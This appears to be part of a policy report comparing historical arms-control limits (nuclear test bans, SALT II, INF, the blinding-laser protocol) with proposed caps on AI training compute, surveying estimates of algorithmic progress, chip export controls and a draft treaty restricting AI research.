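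In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground chamber to weaken the seismic signal (VCDNP 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that the American estimate of the magnitude was about 2.75 and that the test-ban treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart.

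With the constants that seismologists use for Semipalatinsk, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of explosive, since (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 is −2.27, the logarithm of 0.0054 kilotons. The formula may not hold for such a small event at another site. Decoupling can weaken a signal by a factor of up to about 70, so a muffled explosion of that magnitude could have yielded as much as 380 tonnes. That is still below the yield the network is sure to detect. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, puts the network's capability at about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield, and says it detected all six North Korean tests.

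The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the data on the 2020 event inconclusive. The association campaigns for the treaty, but its explanation of why compliance is hard to verify is sound. The five main nuclear powers understand the treaty to ban any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and distant sensors cannot confirm that no such explosion has occurred. Short-notice inspections could help settle such cases, but only once the treaty is in force. Designers can learn something about how plutonium behaves from a test of a few tonnes, but such a test cannot show that a full warhead works.

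The moratorium was still holding in November 2026. That month, a Russian diplomat said that Moscow would respond in proportion to any test, and that it would be too optimistic to rule one out (Comănescu 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). In October, Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported that Washington was seeking to exchange visits to nuclear sites with Beijing. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable and no plan for arms-control talks.

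### Counting every missile of a type

Under SALT II, every launcher for a type of missile tested with MIRVs counted as a MIRV launcher. The treaty named three American and four Soviet types that had already been tested this way. Some of the Soviet missiles carried a single large warhead in service, but their launchers still counted.

The rule could overstate the number of MIRVs but not easily understate it. A government could avoid the overcount for a type of missile by not testing MIRVs on it. SALT II also capped the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM at the largest number already tested. This held the Soviet SS-18 to ten, although it could have carried more.

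Neither government gave up any MIRVs in SALT II. The treaty allowed each side 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, of which 820 could be for ICBMs. When they signed in 1979, the United States had 1,046 and the Soviet Union 752, so both had room to grow. The limit on ICBMs seems to have restrained the Soviet Union, which reached 818 in the 1980s and stopped there. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments broadly kept to it until 1986. Reagan renounced its limits that year, and the United States exceeded one of them by arming another bomber with cruise missiles.

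### A class of missiles reduced to zero

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. The treaty enforced a limit on performance by setting the permitted number of missiles at zero. Because it listed the banned missiles by name, any SS-20 or Pershing II found after the destruction was complete was a violation, and inspectors did not need to measure its range.

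The INF Treaty went beyond what either side would have done alone. Gorbachev even included the SS-23, which his officers said could fly only 400 km and so fell outside the ban. But both sides kept substitutes. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and it let each side remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles. The United States reused some Pershing II warheads in bombs.

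The ban worked less well against a missile that the treaty did not list. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, beyond 500 km. The treaty let a state test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. American officials said that Russia had flown the 9M729 a long distance from a fixed launcher and then a short distance from a mobile one, and so developed a banned weapon through tests that each looked legal. Russia said that the missile could fly only 480 km. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers the missile's launch canister, but American officials replied that a display could not prove the missile's range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the parties were again arguing about performance.

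The United States left the treaty in August 2019, partly because of Russia's missile. Van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs (2022), in *Shifting sands of strategic stability*, a study for a Dutch research centre, write that Washington also wanted to develop such missiles for the western Pacific. China had never joined the treaty, and the American commander in the region told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated it. The United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after leaving.

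### Lasers that blind

By the early 1990s several countries were working on lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes. In October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, governments added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. They agreed not to use or transfer any laser weapon specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

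The ban came after these weapons existed but before armies had adopted them widely. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the United States cancelled a portable laser programme that month. The protocol does not forbid research, production or possession, and has no provision for inspection. It also does not cover accidental blinding when soldiers aim a laser at an enemy's optical equipment.

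The states that banned blinding lasers gave up little of military value, since soldiers can disable opponents in many other ways. They also kept dazzlers, lasers that overwhelm the eyes temporarily, which American troops later used at checkpoints in Iraq. Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends on power, distance and exposure, so a dazzler may cause lasting injury at close range. The ban avoids this measurement problem because it applies only to lasers designed to blind permanently. Armies have kept to it for three decades without any monitoring. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a deal needs no monitoring if a state would gain no more from the forbidden weapon than it saves through the deal.

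### Why these limits worked

The test bans, the type rule and the INF Treaty all replaced measurements with yes-or-no questions about whether an explosion had happened, whether a missile type had flown with MIRVs, and whether any SS-20s existed. The worst disputes were over things that still had to be measured, such as a seismic event of a few tonnes or the range of a new cruise missile.

The negotiators also chose times when nobody had to give up a programme halfway through, as the MIRV proposals of 1970 would have required. The nuclear powers stopped testing after completing a series, SALT II counted MIRVs after both sides had deployed them, and the laser ban came before armies depended on the weapon. The INF Treaty is the main exception, and the Soviet leadership accepted it during a rapid change in relations with the West.

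All five agreements also left a substitute open, whether underground tests, accuracy, missiles at sea or ordinary weapons. Gessert and Cover had set the opposite condition, that no uncontrolled weapon should do the job of the limited one as well. Meeting that condition makes a limit more useful, but governments sign more readily when they have a substitute. Five successes are no guide to how often a similar formula would fail, because failed proposals that met the same conditions have left less of a record.

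### Limiting missions instead of weapons

In 1978 Christoph Bertram, then director of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, proposed that governments limit the missions their forces could carry out rather than particular weapons. He thought technology changed too quickly for a list of weapons to stay useful. An agreement between two states not to build the ability to hunt each other's missile submarines, for example, would cover a new sonar or underwater drone as well as existing torpedoes. Neither side would gain by inventing something the drafters had not foreseen.

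The ABM Treaty came close to this approach, since it restricted the defence of a country against long-range missiles. But the parties ended up arguing over which interceptors could perform that mission, which shows the weakness of the idea. Most forces can perform several missions. The ships and aircraft that hunt missile submarines also protect merchant convoys, so a government cannot give up the ability to hunt those submarines without weakening its convoy protection. An outsider would have to judge a whole force, including its training and plans, and would face the same difficulty as the delegates who tried to define offensive weapons in 1932.

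Some recent proposals apply a narrower version of Bertram's idea to conduct in peacetime. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) discusses a proposal that the United States, Russia and China keep their satellites at least 700 km from each other's high-altitude satellites, including those that warn of missile attack. This rule would be easy to check because other states could track an approaching satellite. Péczeli also suggests a promise not to launch cyber operations against another state's nuclear command systems, which she admits would be difficult to verify and would rest on the threat of retaliation in kind.

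### Slowing modernization

The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, capped the numbers of tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons but let each state replace old ones with better ones. Krause (1991), in *Post-Helsinki Conventional Arms Control*, warned that such upgrades could undo the treaty's benefits. Forces that were balanced in 1991 might not stay balanced if one state bought stealth aircraft or more accurate missiles, and a gap in quality would matter more once numbers were low.

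Krause expected modernization to continue at its Cold War pace unless an agreement stopped it, because scientists, armed services and defence firms drove much of it whatever the threat. He also argued that limits on numbers save little money when each weapon costs more. In constant dollars, an M-1 tank cost three times as much as the M-60 it replaced, and unit costs were rising by about 5 per cent a year.

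He proposed to move in steps:

- States would first exchange information on production rates and plans for replacing weapons.
- They would then restrict the deployment of particular new technologies, such as stealth aircraft or hypervelocity missiles, perhaps by allowing only a set number.
- Later they might limit production rates.
- In the more distant future they might restrict tests of prototypes, without trying to control basic research.

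Krause's most radical suggestion was to reverse the burden of proof, so that governments would assume a technically better weapon harmed security unless someone could show that it helped.

Krause raised the main objections himself. Verification would be extremely difficult, especially where a state refitted existing aircraft or tanks. The United States had just used its technological lead to defeat Iraq, and it would not restrict weapons it might need outside Europe. Limits on research topics, research spending or military uses of civilian technology were "virtually impossible to implement". It is also hard to say which weapons are destabilizing, though he thought governments could settle this by discussing their military plans. In July 1992 the European governments reached a further agreement, but it capped numbers of troops.

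### Hypersonic and autonomous weapons

Recent proposals mostly concern weapons that a count would reveal little about. Metis' *Conventional arms control and emerging technologies* (2020), a study from the Bundeswehr University in Munich, gives the example of twenty unmanned vehicles. An inspector can easily count them, but they are much more effective if their software lets them fight as a swarm.

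Hypersonic gliders are the easier case. A rocket carries the glider to the edge of space, from where it manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at several kilometres per second. Altmann (2020) explains in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order* that the glider stays below the horizon of ground radars for longer than an ordinary warhead and can steer around missile defences. The state under attack has less warning and cannot tell where the glider is heading. The Metis study recommends a moratorium on tests, which would be easy to verify because the launches are conspicuous.

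Getting all the states to want a moratorium is difficult. Russia already has Avangard gliders in service, so a moratorium now would leave it with a tested weapon and keep others from finishing theirs, as the American offer on MIRVs would have done in 1970. Péczeli suggests that a successor to New START could instead count ground-launched intercontinental gliders or set a separate cap on gliders. This would be more practical than a ban, but it would again limit numbers and not quality. American hypersonic weapons are designed for conventional warheads, unlike the Russian and Chinese ones, so an equal cap would cover different kinds of forces.

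Van Hooft and colleagues rate ten technologies on how easily states can produce, acquire, deploy and use them. They find that hypersonic missiles are hard to produce and spread but easy to use once a state has them. On that reasoning, controls on materials and exports would do more to limit them than rules about their use.

The Metis study recommends rules of conduct for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A single software setting may switch a weapon from human to automatic control, so an inspector cannot identify an autonomous weapon by looking at it. Governments could instead promise not to leave decisions about killing to machines, either in a binding protocol or, more realistically, in a political declaration. They have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2013 but by 2020 had agreed only on eleven guiding principles.

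Péczeli favours this kind of guardrail for most new technologies. She argues that arms control should restrain their most dangerous uses rather than try to stop their development. She also concludes from the Washington naval conference that the easiest agreements cover what states have already decided not to do. The United States, for instance, could offer to formalize its decision not to build nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons. Such an agreement may discourage other states from building them, but it would not change US plans.

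Altmann wants governments to ban dangerous weapons before deployment, and he notes that researchers have proposed such bans on space weapons, hypersonic tests and autonomous weapons. States have taken up some of these kinds of proposals, but he concedes that military technology as a whole has not slowed, probably because governments trusted their own strength more than cooperation. He expects that a ban on autonomous weapons would have to come from a separate treaty among willing states, like the one on land mines, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Investigators might verify compliance after an attack, but they would need the weapon's records to establish whether a person or a program had chosen the target, and the state that fired it would hold those records.

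## What algorithmic progress does to a cap on AI computing power

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the number of arithmetic operations they perform is the model's training compute. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, so governments that wanted to restrain AI could agree to cap training compute. Such a cap resembles the SALT I limit on launchers, because it restricts something outsiders can count and leaves developers free to improve their methods. Algorithmic progress, which lets a model reach the same performance with less compute, would make models more capable under the cap, as MIRVs and better guidance made missiles more capable under SALT I in the 1970s.

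*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the agreement this would require. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours international limits on AI. Under his plan, governments would ban training runs above a threshold, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as they leave the factory. They would also restrict research that weakened the threshold.

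### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI chips, like missile silos, are fairly easy to find. Barnett writes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and that a small number of factories make nearly all the most advanced chips. Better algorithms can come from a few researchers, and satellites can't detect algorithms.

Unlike a missile, compute is only an ingredient of what a rival fears, much as enriched uranium and plutonium are ingredients of nuclear weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of American export controls on advanced chips as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". Compute is harder to ration than fissile material, though. A nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of plutonium, so inspectors know roughly how much missing material would matter. Nobody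 knows the minimum compute needed for a model of a given ability, and the smallest amount that has proved sufficient keeps falling.

A threshold on training runs caps the size of each run but not the number of smaller runs a developer can carry out, so it is closer to the 35,000-ton limit on battleships or the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests than to a cap on launchers. Like kilotons, computing operations at least give negotiators one agreed unit.

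The biggest difference is that AI is easier to copy than weapons are. A state that steals a missile design still has to build the missile, but a laboratory that learns of a better algorithm can use it almost at once. A trained model is also a file. According to Barnett, the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, and a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Inspectors could watch the superpowers destroy their missiles under the INF Treaty, but they could not confirm that a developer had deleted every copy of a forbidden model.

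Whether copying undermines a cap depends on the cap's purpose. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by the research group Epoch AI, points out that if two laboratories benefit equally from a new technique, a tenfold gap in compute between them stays tenfold. A cap meant to preserve a balance between rivals might therefore still work as better algorithms spread. But their spread would undermine a cap meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, because every laboratory below the threshold would move closer to being able to train one.

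### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers combine compute and algorithms in a single measure, effective compute. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor *g* each year, a model trained with *C* operations after *t* years has an effective compute of

*E* = *C* × *gᵗ*

measured in operations of the starting year. Doubling efficiency thus makes up exactly for halving compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better hardware adds a factor of 1.5 a year, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. Multiplied together, these raise effective compute by about 11 times a year. A fixed cap would remove the first two factors and leave the third.

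The third factor is the hardest to measure. The usual figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The 95 per cent interval ran from 5 to 14 months (5.3x to 1.8x a year). The study covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. It also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which one co-author now calls clearly false.

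Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider range of tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, and then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method, and they had enough data for only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, and among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

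The estimates were 5x and 4x for two of the families and 20x for the third. Including the statistical error in each, they range from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the third family's result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also calculated that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year to a model trained with fixed compute. Leading models had been gaining 0.55 points a year in total, so on the central estimate more than half of the yearly improvement would continue under a cap.

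*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives a much higher estimate. It measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. For each of several scores on a public index, it finds the models that set successive records for reaching that score with the least compute, and fits a line through them. The median result is 16x a year and a weighted average is about 60x.

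A single unusual model can skew these figures. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a rate of 2x a year at one score and nearly 30,000x at another. The trend line for the second score began with Grok 3, which was trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with roughly a tenth as much, a difference that a week of research can't plausibly explain. Leaving out Grok 3 and one other large model lowered the weighted average to 44x and left the median at 16x. The paper's overall guess for catch-up progress is 20x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

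Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers use large models to train small ones, a technique called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the ability of the larger model BERT and needed about 3 per cent of the compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT. Most catch-up estimates also exclude the compute used to train the larger model, as would a cap that counted only the final training run.

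Newer work has not narrowed the range. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guesses about 10x a year for all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Two other sources give figures near 3x, but neither confirms the 2024 result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* only quotes a guess of about 4x in 2025 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about 3x a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, but its figure is for the cost of running a model.

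Progress may also be uneven across abilities. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a model could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, the limits estimated from older models described newer ones well. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. A cap might therefore hold back some abilities for years and others hardly at all.

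### A cap that has to keep falling

Suppose governments cap training at 10^25 operations, which is no more than developers used for the leading models of 2025. The table applies the formula for effective compute to this cap. The last column shows how low the cap would have to be after three years to keep effective compute at 10^25.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute after three years | Cap needed to hold it constant |
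|---|---|---|
| 3x (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 2.7×10^26 | 3.7×10^23 |
| 6x (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 2.2×10^27 | 4.6×10^22 |
| 10x (Epoch AI's later guess) | 10^28 | 10^22 |
| 16x (MIRI, median) | 4.1×10^28 | 2.4×10^21 |
| 60x (MIRI, weighted average) | 2.2×10^30 | 4.6×10^19 |

If algorithms improve 3x a year under a fixed cap, effective compute grows 27 times in three years (3³), and at 6x a year it grows 216 times (6³). The cap still slows growth, because at the growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*, effective compute without a cap would grow about 1,400 times over the same period, about 53 times as much as with the cap.

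Diplomacy is slow compared with algorithmic progress. American and Russian negotiators took four years to agree on the 1997 line between permitted and forbidden missile defences. If algorithmic progress tripled effective compute each year, effective compute under a fixed cap would grow 81-fold in that time. Governments could instead write a schedule of cuts to the cap into the agreement, but they would have to choose a rate. If they planned for 3x a year and the true rate was 6x, effective compute would be eight times the intended level after three years. The opposite error would leave it at an eighth of the intended level.

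Lowering the cap also makes it harder to check. Nvidia's H100, an advanced chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so eight of them running nonstop at full speed would need about 40 years to complete 10^25 operations. If the compute needed for the same ability fell 3x a year, then after about three years and four months of progress, those eight chips could reach that ability in one year. At 6x a year, about two years of progress would be enough. Real chips run below full speed, which would add some months, but Barnett's conclusion holds. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and if a single consumer chip were ever enough, limits on compute would probably become unworkable.

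The right rate depends on which danger governments want to prevent. The catch-up rate applies if they worry that someone below the cap will reproduce an existing model, since larger models already exist and can help train smaller ones. The frontier rate is a better guide for models more capable than any yet built, because there would be no larger model to learn from. MIRI's 16x to 60x comes from a period when developers kept training larger models, so it would probably overstate progress towards new abilities under a cap that everyone obeyed.

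A cap on training compute also doesn't cover the compute used to run a finished model. Reasoning models give better answers by using more of this compute on each question. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved as much on some tests as they would have with ten times the training compute. This gives developers an obvious way around the cap, much as navies turned to cruisers after the 1922 Washington Treaty limited battleships.

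### Gains that appear only at scale

The table assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that this is not true of the largest gains. They trained small language models, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, which modern language models use, the improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

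A comparison of Transformers with LSTMs at several sizes found that the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a low standard of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Projected to 2023 compute levels, all the improvements since 2012 together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year. For runs of 10^16 operations, the total reduction might be only 20 times. The move to Transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against data accounted for 88 per cent of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale.

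If this is right, some of the measured algorithmic progress came from the growth of compute, which let developers exploit a few good ideas more fully. A fixed cap would stop that part of the progress. A falling cap would reverse some of the efficiency gains already made, so it would not need to fall as far as the table suggests.

The evidence at the largest scales is indirect. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs, while the projections reach 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or the later stages of training. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent improvement, partly because models improved over a year in which training compute grew little. A cap on compute would not stop developers from improving their data.

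### Does a cap slow research or redirect it?

SALT I let missile designers keep testing anything it did not restrict. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a cap on computing power may restrict their experiments as well as their products, and could therefore act partly as a test ban.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out how tight a cap would have to be to slow algorithmic progress. He listed 36 improvements in pre-training used in two openly available models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

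| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the experiments | Hardware, in trillions of operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Basic design of modern language models | 4×10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps values inside the network stable | 1.4×10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Divides a large model's memory among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Speeds up a central calculation | 6.2×10^20 | 2,540 |

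The hardware used for the Transformer was less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also expected American export controls to have little effect on its rate in rival states.

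However, among innovations that used a measurable amount of computing power, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 10^24 operations, more than the cap of 3.7×10^23 that the 3x case reaches after three years. A cap at that level could begin to slow research if it covered all of a project's experiments together. But researchers tend to use the hardware they have, so the rising totals do not prove that they need that much.

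Barnett lists several reasons for caution. Published papers leave out failed experiments, which may use far more compute than successful ones, and many leave out later tests at full scale. His catalogue also leaves out anything that companies kept secret. He counts every innovation equally, although the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that one or two mattered far more than the rest. However, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, and might turn to methods that suit small training runs. A cap would then push research towards methods that weaken it.

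The Transformer's modest compute requirements do not settle the matter either, because an idea may take little compute to discover but much more to recognise as important. A University of Chicago team concluded in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues also expect limits on compute to make some improvements harder to find, because the advantage of those improvements hardly shows in small tests.

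Economists ask whether researchers can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If it is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and a firm short of compute can largely make up for it with more or better researchers. If it is below one, they are complements, and the shortage limits what additional researchers can achieve.

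The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first model uses the total compute available for research and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute easily. The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, and it gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

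Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right. They had 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every firm always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed much over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

They did not study caps, but their definitions suggest that the type of cap matters a great deal. In the second model, the number of experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute used to train the largest models. Suppose that a developer has four units of compute and spends three on training and one on research. If a cap limits training to one unit and the developer moves the other two to research, its research compute triples, and the number of experiments it can run at the size of its largest model rises ninefold, from 1/3 to 3.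 Research at the capped scale would speed up in either model. This is close to Huntington's channelling, except that the developer redirects chips rather than money saved on launchers.

The developer might instead use the spare chips to serve customers, in which case research would gain nothing. A limit on all of a developer's chips would free no compute, and it would also restrict any AI systems that do research, since they need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers as separate bottlenecks. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI had contributed no research labour before 2025, so their estimates are of little use for predicting how a limit would work once it does.

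### Chinese laboratories under chip controls

The closest real case to a cap on AI computing power is the United States' restriction of exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which began in October 2022 and was tightened in 2023 and 2024. The rules define restricted chips by performance thresholds, and Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with them. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek used H800s for two of its best-known models, V3 and R1. R1, released in January 2025, performed nearly as well as the best American models and cost much less to develop.

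John Bansemer and Kyle Miller, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thought the controls had helped to produce this efficiency. In CSET's *DeepSeek's release of an open-weight frontier AI model*, they write that limits on compute "likely catalysed" some of the company's innovations, citing memory management and the use of synthetic data.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects the claim that the controls backfired by making DeepSeek more efficient. American companies also work constantly to get more from a fixed amount of compute, so DeepSeek's gains need not have come from scarcity. RAND adds that scarcity holds companies back as well as giving them a reason to be efficient. In testimony to Congress, the policy analyst Gregory Allen traced part of DeepSeek's skill to High-Flyer, the trading firm it grew out of, which already worked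 intensively on making computers run faster. DeepSeek might have been unusually efficient without any controls.

The controls were also not a real cap. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) finds that DeepSeek still needed highly sophisticated chips and got them through gaps and delays in the rules. The case therefore shows what a capable laboratory did with somewhat worse hardware, but it is much weaker evidence of what one would do under a strict limit. A better test would compare the efficiency of Chinese and American laboratories before and after 2022, at similar levels of compute. Even that would be difficult, because DeepSeek published papers on its techniques, which Barnett's catalogue drew on and American competitors could also read.

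## Whether algorithmic research could be limited directly

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Governments could keep lowering the cap or restrict algorithmic research. A restriction on research would be a limit on quality, so its drafters would have to define the forbidden improvement, find a way to check for it, and offer terms that both the leading country and its rivals would accept.

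### A draft treaty that restricts research

Draft treaties on AI training go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, drafts an agreement that would restrict research as well as compute. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until developers know how to build it safely, and they think the halt might have to last for decades.

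The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, and a technical body would run the agreement from day to day. The limits on compute depend on the size of the training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
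| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 operations, so the ban would start a little below the level of the leading models of 2025. Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. A group outside the monitoring system, running 16 H100s at half speed, could therefore reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

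The draft's Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" raise its capabilities or "dramatically" cut the compute it needs;
- ways of training a model across scattered sites, or of evading the thresholds;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Research for a particular purpose, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. The technical body would sort restricted research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited one. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to punish people who carried it out.

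### Defining an improvement

Algorithmic efficiency has no agreed unit like the kiloton, which nuclear negotiators could use for yield. Researchers calculate it by dividing the compute that an old method needs to reach a chosen score by the compute that a new method needs, and the ratio depends on the score. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the Transformer with the older LSTM gave very different ratios at different scores. A treaty that banned methods more than, for example, twice as efficient as existing ones would have to specify a test, a score and a model size, and laboratories could dispute each of those.

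The tests also become outdated quickly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments that people can solve completely. When it came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on 3 September the model scored 62.7 per cent with standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with software that uses features OpenAI had designed. Negotiators who had defined dangerous progress by this test in the spring would have had little use for it by the autumn, and would have had to decide which of the two September scores counted. Neither score shows how much of the gain came from better algorithms and how much from more compute.

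The gap between the two scores came from software outside the trained model. Article VIII covers methods for training AI, and the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that do not change a trained model, such as prompting. But the commentary says the ban should also cover advances in the algorithms used when a model runs, so a government could defend either reading.

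Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" raise the same problem of definition as heavy missiles did in 1972. Scher and colleagues leave such questions to the technical body, which could revise the limits as research changed. Like the superpowers' Standing Consultative Commission, it could adjust definitions but would struggle to make either government give up something it wanted.

The draft has a better rule for larger training runs. Any run above 10^22 operations may use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors would check whether a method is on the list without having to judge how good it is. The most successful limits on weapons depended on yes-or-no questions of this kind. An approved list also puts the burden of proof on those who want to use a new method, as Krause wanted for conventional weapons in 1991.

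The list does not apply to small experiments. About half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took around 10^21 operations or less, a tenth of the level at which monitoring begins, so researchers could have discovered them without telling anyone.

### What outsiders could observe

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), one of the drafters, lists 28 measures that might help governments verify compliance with a ban on research. He leaves open which research they should ban, but he concedes that under most realistic definitions, inspectors could not tell whether a chip's use broke the rule just by classifying what the chip was doing. The table groups the main measures by what they observe.

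| What inspectors could watch | What it might reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training on large monitored clusters | A new method when somebody first uses it at scale | Small experiments, and anything in a secret data centre |
| Researchers' jobs and movements | Experts who drop out of sight or gather in one place | Unknown researchers, and research done by AI systems |
| Publications | Open defiance, and the state of public knowledge | Anything a laboratory keeps to itself |
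| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects that employ many people | Small, loyal teams |
| Code and records at declared companies | Forbidden work, including accidental breaches | Groups that never declared themselves, and work on private machines |
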